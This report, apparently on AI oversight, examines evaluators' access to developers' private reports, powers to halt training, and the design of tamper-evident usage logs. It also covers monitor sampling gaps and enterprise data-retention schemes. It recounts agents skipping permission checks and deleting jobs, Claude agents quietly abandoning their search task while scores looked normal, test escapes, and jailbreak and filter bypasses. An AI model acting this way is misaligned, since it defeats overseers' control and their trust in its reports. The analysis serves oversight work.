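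In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

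METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Readers of the public version in August would have thought Anthropic was clearly below a doubling. The public did not learn until November that it was too close to call, which readers of the private version would already have known.

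Anthropic's best estimate was below two, so its public sentence was not false, and an auditor who checked only for false statements would have approved it. Finding the problem required someone who could compare the public and private versions and was free to publish the difference. This is one of the strongest arguments for giving evaluators a developer's private reports.

### OpenAI's rules on staff conversations and internal models

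OpenAI's agreements restrict publication in different ways. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded subversion and the other on tests, internal use and whether anyone could detect subversion. According to Apollo's account of the terms, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

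That last condition is hard to enforce, because a damaging fact about an internal monitor is usually also confidential. OpenAI could withhold such a fact for both reasons and truthfully mention only one. A better rule would require the company to explain what harm publication would do, and let someone else decide whether that harm was likely.

Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or attestation, to publish what it knows only from employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

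Attestation can strengthen a report, since a company will find it hard to deny a fact it has formally confirmed. But it also gives OpenAI some control over the evidence that outsiders are least able to get elsewhere. Readers can judge how OpenAI used that control by how often it declined. One refusal in thirty requests might reflect a disagreement about facts, whereas fifteen would suggest that the company was using the rule to suppress information.

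Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce's staff will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its users and the released models did not, the public report would omit the deception and could give readers the wrong impression of OpenAI even if everything in it were accurate.

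Anthropic's terms were better on this point because they let METR publish a conclusion about the pace of work inside the company, though without most of the evidence.

OpenAI partly makes up for the restriction by letting the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The committee can halt a release, so the most serious findings will reach people who can act on them and who could not later claim that nobody told them. The public will not know what the committee read. The committee could publish how many serious findings about internal models it received and how many it acted on without revealing anything about the models themselves.

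### Explaining the limits of one's own work

Apollo Research considers the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work essential to its pilot. It calls this "meta-transparency". In November, METR had a similar right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

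A statement of this kind lets readers put less weight on a conclusion when much of the evidence is missing. It also makes heavy redaction embarrassing for the developer. Both Bot Mutiny and Brinsa put Anthropic's redactions in their headlines, an embarrassment the company would have avoided if METR had been required to keep quiet about them.

The evaluators can make the statement more useful by judging the redactions as well as counting them. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it asked four things about the cuts:

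- what kind of information Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether METR agreed with the stated reasons
- whether the cuts struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether they mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

There were only five cuts, each with a footnote. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, and METR agreed with that label.

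But telling readers what is missing does not give them the information. Readers of the November assessment know that the estimates of algorithmic progress are missing, but not whether those estimates would make them more worried or less. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what it had agreed to hide. Evaluators also can't report gaps they don't know about. Transluce will publish which of its access requests OpenAI declined, but that list will leave out any document Transluce didn't know to request.

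The right also helps only if evaluators are willing to use it. Bot Mutiny reports METR's warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A contract could reduce this pressure by requiring every report to include a statement about redactions, so evaluators would not have to decide whether to complain.

### Replies, corrections and escalation

Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee responsible for safety formally accountable for the developer's response to published findings. The developer would publish a follow-up report listing the recommendations it intended to adopt, with a plan for each, and then report on its progress. It could still reject a recommendation, but it would have to do so publicly.

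METR's May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published in February, led to a correction of this kind. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied on a staff survey that was too small, and its questions were not detailed enough. It also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields.

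METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it prepared two reviews, one of the version it first received and one that accounted for the expected changes. It published both, explained the differences in an appendix, and recommended that readers use the original review. If METR had published only the updated review, readers would have seen a corrected report and a milder assessment, and would not have known how weak the first version was. Every evaluator whose comments lead to changes before publication should do the same.

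A fix to a system is harder to verify than a correction to a document. After METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the live system. According to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this. The finding is public, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the monitor works. An agreement to test a system should also cover a retest after the developer fixes it.

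Evaluators need someone else to report to if the developer doesn't act. Charnock and colleagues propose that they take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government agency if that fails. Transluce can already take concerns, including disputes over redactions, to OpenAI's committee.

These routes need deadlines too. A contract could require that a serious concern go automatically to the board after 30 days without a repair, and to an agency after another 60. Evaluators could then escalate without accusing anyone of bad faith, and a manager could not keep the matter at the lowest level by promising to fix it soon. A danger that could cause harm within days should go to the board and the agency at the same time.

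### Who could halt a training run or a release

An overseer who can warn a board or an agency may still be unable to stop the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what it has done. The person with this ability must also have something to lose by failing to use it. According to the paper, outsiders can ask, warn or publish at most AI developers, but they cannot stop anything.

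They propose three stages:

1. **Publication.** The developer names the people who can stop a training run, a release or an agent that is already running. It gives the date the arrangement began and figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and states whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop. A company can do this alone and immediately.
2. **Contract.** The developer gives an outside supervisor the power to stop its work.
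3. **Law.** A statute makes the arrangement binding, so that the developer cannot end it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for the first stage now. It would cost little and could show a company that nobody is clearly in charge of stopping an agent in the middle of the night. But publishing the name of an employee who can stop a training run gives outsiders no power over that employee.

A contract could let an evaluator, or a separate supervisor that receives the evaluators' findings, pause a developer's work. The developer and whoever holds this power would have to agree in advance on what triggers a pause, much as stock exchanges set how far prices must fall before trading stops. For example, the supervisor might be allowed to pause a training run for ten days if a model had tried to disable its monitor, while an arbitrator decided whether the pause should continue. The developer would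 lose time and pay for idle computers, but it could resume training from its last saved checkpoint.

Releases need a different rule because some are irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that customers reach through its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control over an irreversible decision exists only if someone can prevent it. The supervisor should therefore have to approve a release of weights before it happens, instead of having a right to object afterwards.

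The weakness of a contract is that the developer can decline to renew it, or break it and pay damages. A statute could let an agency order a halt and punish a company that ignored the order. US federal law gives no agency this power over AI. Anthropic's proposal for a government veto covers only deployment, so a training run could continue under it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also have developers publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it. In November, METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days after that date. Such delays matter because even a supervisor with full power to stop a release could do little if the verdict came afterwards.

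### A check that the developer can end

Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. On this view, a check that the developer can end is not a check at all, and may be worse than nothing because the public will believe that somebody is in charge. The objection also applies to OpenAI's assessors and to any power to halt work that exists only in a contract.

The usual reply is that voluntary access builds the skill that a law would depend on. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among banks, and that statutes made it binding only later. Of the fifty older accountability mechanisms they examined, almost all began with one party adopting a single rule without waiting for the others. This is encouraging, but a list of familiar mechanisms is likely to omit voluntary schemes that never became binding and have since been forgotten.

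The reply has better support in what evaluators have learned this year. In March, METR had one person testing part of one monitoring system. By November, it had learned which internal measures are most informative about the speed of AI research, and which of them a company will fight to keep secret. Legislators would need to know both before writing a useful right to demand evidence. Cotra argues that there are still no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. If a law required auditors to certify those claims today, the certificates would mean very little.

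However, legislators could settle now who may enter, what happens to an evaluator's report and who can order a pause, because none of these decisions requires knowing how to measure a model's intentions. They could leave the technical standards to an agency that updates them.

The reply is therefore a good reason to start with voluntary access, but not to keep relying on it. Developers that give this reply should commit to a date by which an outsider will be able to halt their work, under a contract that they cannot end during a dispute. They should also support a law applying the same rule to their competitors, since a company that stops alone may lose its place to one that doesn't.

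## Deciding what usage logs must record

An overseer who can publish findings or halt a training run still has to work out what a model did, often weeks later. How much they can learn depends on what the developer recorded at the time. The developer can't log an agent's commands retroactively, so it has to choose which fields to log before it knows what it will need to investigate.

### The fields and the questions they answer

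The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, publishes a list of what organisations should log when they connect language models to their own systems. The list includes identities, prompts, tool calls, the documents a model retrieved and changes to settings. A frontier developer needs to log more than this, because its agents start other agents and its staff can switch safeguards off.

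| Field | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person or agent | The account, the login method, the device, and the person responsible for an automated account | Who or what made the request? |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint and the version of its standing instructions | Can anyone run the same model again? |
| Input | The prompt, and every document or web page the model retrieved | What influenced the model, and did an attacker plant any of it? |
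| Output | The text, and where it went, such as an email or a program | What did the model produce, and who received it? |
| Written reasoning | The full text, before anyone shortens it | What did the model write before it acted? |
| Tool calls | The command, its target, the result and the amount of data returned | What did the model do to other systems? |
| Permissions | What the account could reach at that moment, and what the developer meant it to reach | Did the model go beyond its limits, or were the limits wrong? |
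| Parent and child agents | Which agent started this one, with what instructions, and which agents it started | Where did the task begin, and how far did it spread? |
| Safeguard settings | Which filters and monitors were on, and who last changed them | Should something have blocked this? |
| Alerts and human decisions | Every warning, who reviewed it, what they decided and why | Who knew, and when? |

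The written reasoning is more reliable for some models than for others. Developers try not to reward or penalise it during training, because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally done so in 0.2% of training episodes for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful to monitors. An investigator therefore needs to know which model wrote the reasoning before deciding how far to trust it.

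A customer's log may not contain a model's full reasoning. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a commentary published on a security blog, explains that Anthropic has summarised its models' reasoning by default since Claude Opus 4 to make it harder for rivals to train on the original. A company investigating its own agent would have only the summary and would have to ask Anthropic for the full reasoning.

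The log should record human decisions because people can also dismiss valid warnings. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. If the log records who dismissed each warning and why, an overseer can check whether one team keeps dismissing the same kind of warning.

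Where full prompts are too sensitive to keep, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing redacted text, or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) with the time, user and model. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a suspected prompt, but not to read an unknown one. That may be enough for a small firm's chatbot, but not for a developer trying to understand why its own agent attacked somebody.

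### Customers, staff, contractors and testers

Four groups use a developer's models under different conditions, and the log should keep them apart.

Customer use is usually the most private kind of AI use, but it is also where links between requests matter most, because each step of a hacking campaign can look harmless alone. Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or key against that customer, and rud.is reports that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. How long a provider may keep such records is a separate dispute.

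Internal use involves wider permissions and unreleased models, so its logs need to record every field in full. Stix and colleagues recommend rules on which employees may use the most advanced internal systems and under what conditions. Without a log, nobody could check whether staff followed those rules.

Contractors often work on the developer's internal platforms. The developer may know them only by a number that a vendor assigned, so the vendor has to keep a record of which person had which number.

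During testing, the developer may switch safeguards off, and the testers may be trying to provoke bad behaviour. The log therefore needs to include the scope of the test, meaning the permitted targets and actions, or an investigator cannot tell a successful test from a real attack. Since August, Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to put the scope in every prompt. When such a test runs on the outside organisation's computers, the developer has the model's prompts and outputs, and the tester has the network logs. Their contract should require both to keep their records and share them after an incident.

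The system can use these labels to control who may read an entry, but it should write every entry regardless of its label. Otherwise, a wrong label could stop the recording and leave a gap in the log where someone made a mistake.

### Why log all internal use

Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* that developers should at least log every internal use of their frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards for signs of scheming, and follow up on anything worrying. Staff use unreleased models to write security-critical code and to analyse safety tests, so a misbehaving model could weaken the systems that are supposed to contain it. Adler thinks an AI developer is more like a laboratory that handles pathogens, where a leak would harm people outside, than a carmaker, which can test a prototype on its own grounds without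 endangering pedestrians.

An incident at Anthropic supports this argument. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff noticed only because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but according to rud.is, the company has no record to confirm this.

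Investigators can also use logs to answer questions that nobody thought to ask at the time. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 stored test transcripts. It later found that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and tests the original search covered. Anyone reading the results of a log search should ask for the same details.

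Reviewing logs afterwards can come too late, since an agent can delete jobs in seconds. Adler accepts this and expects developers to need real-time controls soon. Anthropic has built one for its tests that blocks a model's attempt to escape before the command runs. Stored logs are still useful because a developer can search them again whenever it has a better monitor or a new suspicion, while a real-time monitor checks each action only once.

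Someone also has to read the logs. In one experiment, Anthropic had several Claude agents look for training data that seemed harmless but would make a model misaligned. One agent wrote in a shared notebook that it would stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones, and other agents did the same. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a software blog, points out that the automated scores looked normal throughout. Staff discovered the refusal three days later, when someone wondered why progress was slow and opened the notebook. A log of each agent's conversation alone could miss this sort of influence, so the developer should also record the files that agents share.

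### What it costs

Storing usage logs is cheap. If a developer's staff and agents run one million sessions a day, and each takes up 200 kilobytes (roughly 35,000 words), the logs will fill 200 gigabytes a day, or 6 terabytes in 30 days. Storing 6 terabytes would cost $150 a month at about $25 per terabyte, a typical price for cloud storage. Even if the average session were a hundred times as long, the cost would be $15,000 a month.

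Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. A 200-kilobyte session contains around 50,000 tokens, so a model that read every session would process 50 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, this would cost $50,000 a day, or $1.5 million a month, which is 10,000 times the storage bill.

This helps explain why developers monitor only samples of some traffic. As of Anthropic's August report, one monitor covered all the reasoning and output of the most common agent programs. Another covered 25% of the sessions in which common coding agents might take a consequential action, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. After a filter removed likely false alarms, researchers read around 50 cases a week.

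The cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all happened in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%, according to rud.is. At that rate, a monitor misses a single bad action 499 times out of 500. If an agent took 100 bad actions and the monitor sampled each independently, it would still miss all of them 82% of the time. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It acknowledged that its earlier work had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside organisations, and that it had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

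A developer has no good financial reason to record only a sample of sessions, even though it can reasonably choose to read only some of them. If it records every session, it can still go back to one that the monitor skipped.

The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Employees may ask a company's model about a medical letter or for help with a complaint about their manager. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents checks the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool call results, but that humans see only the interactions that look problematic. That limits casual snooping, but it doesn't stop someone with access to the stored log from searching for a colleague's name.

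Staff also have reason to wonder what else the company will do with the records. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes a tool that captures how Meta's employees use certain applications, including their mouse movements and clicks, to help train AI agents. A company that already holds security logs could easily find a similar use for them, although Meta's data were not security logs. Employees who distrust the log may switch to a personal account with another provider, taking company code with them and leaving the company no record.

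A written rule against using the logs for performance reviews or training would reduce this risk. Logging executives in the same way as everyone else would also help. Anthropic's monitoring still does not cover all employees. A developer that needs exceptions should make them for subjects such as legal advice and health, not for senior people, who can usually do the most damage.

### Making changes visible

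A log is weak evidence if the developer or an intruder can secretly edit it. Cryptography can let outsiders detect edits, though it can't prevent them. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any entry into a 32-byte hash. Changing a single letter produces a completely different hash, and as far as anyone knows, finding two entries with the same hash is infeasible.

In a hash chain, the system calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash. Altering entry 1 therefore changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 2, and so on to the end of the log. An outsider who kept a copy of the final hash can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy.

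A hash chain is slow to check when the log is long. To prove that an early entry belongs to a chain of a billion, the developer would have to supply almost a billion later hashes, or about 32 gigabytes. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the system starts with eight hashes and combines them into four, then two, then a single hash called the root.

To prove that entry 3 is in this tree, the developer supplies the entry and three hashes:

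- the hash of entry 4
- the combined hash of entries 1 and 2
- the combined hash of entries 5 to 8.

The outsider calculates the hash of entry 3, combines it with each of the other hashes in the proof in turn, and checks that the result equals the root. Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A billion is slightly less than 2^30, so proving one entry among a billion takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes.

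Someone outside the developer must hold a copy of the root, because a developer with the only copy could change an entry, recalculate the tree and present the new root as the original. If the developer sends the latest root to an outside body every ten minutes, it can secretly rewrite at most the last ten minutes of entries. The outside body can hold the roots without seeing anyone's prompts. Proofs expose the hashes of neighbouring entries, however, so someone could guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matches. To prevent this, the system should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Web browsers such as Chrome already rely on public logs of this kind to catch false certificates, the files used to verify a website's identity.

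The log could also record the wrong model from the start, for example if an attacker had replaced the model's weights. Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a plan to sign outputs so that checkers can trace them to a specific set of weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that by October 2026 the company had a working prototype of the check and was signing all its internal token traffic, which had caught one rare, harmless error. Anthropic also aims to have central records of all its critical AI development work by 1 January 2027, and to search them with AI for threats from attackers, staff and models.

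None of these methods can reveal an event that the system never recorded. A hash proves only that an entry has not changed since the system hashed it. If an agent runs outside the logging system, the tree will pass every check even though it contains no record of that agent.

### Finding what nobody recorded

A developer can check a log for missing entries by planting events. A tester sends requests with known contents at known times and then looks for them in the log. If the system loses 5% of events at random and the tester plants 59, the chance that all of them reach the log is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The tester therefore has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. The same chance requires 299 planted events if the system loses 1%, and about 3,000 if it loses 0.1%.

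This calculation fails if the losses are all in one place. Suppose the log omits a single platform that carries 5% of the traffic, and the tester does not know the platform exists. The tester will plant events only on the other platforms, and all of them will reach the log, whether there are 59 or 59,000.

Anthropic overlooked a channel like this for eleven months. In May 2025 it began releasing models with filters that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without any screening that would have stopped someone trying to make a weapon. A setting meant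 for internal use had switched off both the filters and the recording of their warnings, so Anthropic still had the transcripts but no warning could reach a reviewer.

Once Anthropic knew, it had a newer model search every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62 conversations, along with 30 from red-teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, but Anthropic could get it only because the setting had not affected the transcripts.

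Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other, similar problems it does not know about. Its February risk report had not considered the contractor platforms, so a tester who planted events only on the platforms in that report would have missed them. Using a contractor's account to ask one question that the filter should block, then looking for the block and the warning, would have exposed the problem. A tester who checked only for the transcript would have found it and missed the problem, so a test needs to follow the event all the way to the reviewer.

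An outsider, not a monitor, revealed another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a developer's models, and used it to access models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. After a tip in April 2026, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes.

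Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was able to review the logs afterwards, so missing records may not have been the main fault in this case. If a log lists each key's owner and permitted models, a simple automatic rule can flag any use outside them. Developers should also make it easy for outsiders to report a problem, since even a good log did not remove the need for a tip here.

To find an unlisted channel, a developer can compare the log with records that other systems keep for other reasons, such as the servers' token counts, the list of active keys or vendors' invoices. If the servers processed 10 billion tokens on Tuesday and the log accounts for only 9.4 billion, someone has to find the other 600 million. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends a similar check, in which an independent service writes a receipt for each request before letting it through, and the developer later matches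 requests against results. It also advises keeping the log running whatever happens to the filters.

Comparing warnings would have exposed the contractor problem. It is implausible that a channel would carry 133 million exchanges in eleven months without a biological warning, particularly when people were using it to provoke answers that should trigger one. Comparing token counts might not have exposed the problem, because Anthropic had the transcripts.

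### The EU AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and those that act as safety components in certain products. The records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 12 specifies the exact fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

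Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

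Even then, the articles will cover little of what frontier developers do internally. An agent that writes code is not high-risk under the Act just because its model is powerful, and the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service. But it does count some systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. A developer that used AI to search its logs for misconduct by employees in Europe might therefore have to keep logs of that AI system but not of its coding agents.

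## Deciding how long logs are kept and who holds them

An investigator can use a log only if it still exists and whoever has it will hand it over. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI argued with their business customers about both conditions. The developers wanted their software to search several weeks of prompts and outputs for signs of attack, but many customers wanted the developers to store nothing.

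### Misuse that no single request reveals

A filter that checks one request at a time can miss an attack whose individual steps look harmless. It can also miss repeated attempts to get past it, as Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. Each refusal looks routine, and only the number of attempts reveals the attack. Larger campaigns can involve many sessions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

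Someone using a company's stolen API key is hard to spot because the requests come from a legitimate account. Those requests may differ from the company's usual ones only in timing, volume or subject, and software cannot detect the difference without logs from earlier weeks.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system must retain some information to detect misuse over time. He thinks the companies' actual disagreement is about how much of the original text a provider needs in addition to the signals its software derives from it.

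### Why banks, hospitals and law firms objected

Most of these customers accepted the security argument. Their difficulty, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, was that a developer storing their data becomes another "trusted data vendor". A bank would then have to notify its customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Other rules govern who may read legally privileged papers, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. Unlike Anthropic's reviewers, those at the bank or hospital are already cleared to read this material.

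Stored data can also leak, or a court can demand it, so a law firm that trusts Anthropic never to train on its files may still prefer that Anthropic not have them.

### From the June rule to the September compromise

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention could keep it for older models but not for these two. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

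By default, no Anthropic staff could read the data, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, automated systems had flagged it. A log that the reviewers could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required otherwise.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In August Anthropic acknowledged that its data retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if competitors did not adopt a similar one.

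OpenAI did not adopt it. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it repeated its promise to approved API customers not to keep their prompts or responses. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, software that would look for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that early customers were already testing it.

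Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The customer would hold the records and Anthropic's software would scan them. More than 100 customers, including several of the largest American banks, had contributed to the design. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reported that Anthropic earned most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The June rule still applied to non-enterprise subscribers.

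Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero data retention. The public test of EFS began 83 days later, and until then Anthropic accepted, for these customers, the gap in detection that it had introduced the June rule to close. Its filters still checked each request, and these customers were probably among the less likely to attack anyone, but a key stolen from them would have been as useful to a thief as any other. A developer that stores more data for safety can lose business to one that stores less, so a legal minimum would be more dependable than each company's own policy.

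### What had launched by December

Both systems existed by early December, though Anthropic's was less than two weeks old. OpenAI began phasing in Private Safety Processing on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective. By late November, OpenAI's documentation listed it as an option for approved customers who set up their own storage.

Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. It worked on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, but was not yet available on Microsoft Foundry, where support was planned. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* had noted in the summer that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

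Anthropic had promised that the new controls would not affect model behaviour, API prices or rate limits, but customers do lose some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers using EFS cannot submit new batch jobs or run agents hosted by Anthropic. A company that depends on either feature would have to give it up to keep custody of its logs.

### Following one request through the system

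Suppose a bank's agent sends a request to Claude Fable 5.2 under EFS. The prompt and answer, encrypted with the bank's keys, go to storage the bank controls at its usual cloud company. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the transfer is complete. The bank sets the access rules and pays for the storage. If the bank uses the model through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service, the cloud company runs the detection software instead of Anthropic.

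Sources differ on how long the bank must keep the records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reported that the 30-day requirement would remain, while The Stack, a technology news site, reported that customers would apply their own retention policies. Both would be right if 30 days were a minimum that customers could extend.

OpenAI's system saves less. According to Convective, it stores an interaction only when a safety classifier (a program that sorts text by risk) refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The encrypted record goes to the customer's storage for 30 days, and the customer may not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location. Storing fewer conversations leaves less to steal, but an investigator could not reconstruct an agent's whole session from a sample. Gogia describes the system as misuse detection, not a forensic record, and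 adds that OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

The detection software then has to decrypt the bank's records and read them. Because the bank holds the keys, it can decide whether to allow this, but if it does, the software can see the text. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* stresses that a promise about what employees can see is different from one about what a company's systems can see. Anthropic's software looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen credentials. It searches a rolling window of traffic, but Anthropic had not disclosed the window's length when Help Net Security examined the plan in *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If the window is short, an attacker could avoid detection by spacing out the steps widely enough, even if the bank kept its records for a year.

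Better hardware could give the bank more control over what happens to the decrypted text. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, recommends confidential computing, which hides data from a computer's operator while the computer processes it. Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running, so the bank could confirm that only the agreed detection program had opened its records. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, since each update replaces the program the bank agreed to.

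If the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which includes no prompts or responses. The bank's security team retrieves it, reads the flagged transcripts in the bank's own storage and reports back to Anthropic. In OpenAI's system, the customer also receives the full alert, and OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

People at Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the bank's conversations under EFS. OpenAI makes a similar promise, except for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review because American law requires it to report them. Anthropic's general documentation allows it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years "even with ZDR" (zero data retention), but does not specify whether this applies to EFS. A bank should get a written answer before relying on EFS.

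### An outside attacker with stolen credentials

Customer custody works best in this case because the customer is the victim and wants to find the thief. The customer's security team can match the flagged requests with its own records of logins and devices, which the developer does not have. But the team must be ready to do this at any hour. Help Net Security notes that under EFS, the customer has to staff the queue of alerts.

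An attacker who has stolen a cloud administrator's password as well as an API key could delete the evidence in the logs or read months of confidential conversations. The customer should therefore keep the logs in a separate account, in storage that blocks deletion until a set date, and should not let the people who run its AI agents administer that account.

This design makes an attack on several companies at once harder to investigate, because each company holds only part of the evidence. Neither developer's announcement explains whether its software can combine records that different customers hold under different encryption keys. If a thief used keys from ten companies, OpenAI could notice ten alerts of the same category in one week, but the companies would have to share their transcripts to establish that one person was responsible.

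### A dishonest employee

Suppose a bank employee uses an agent to look for weaknesses in a competitor's network. EFS could detect this, and the alert would go to colleagues who can find out the employee's job and whether anyone authorised the work. Anthropic would struggle to determine either from the text alone.

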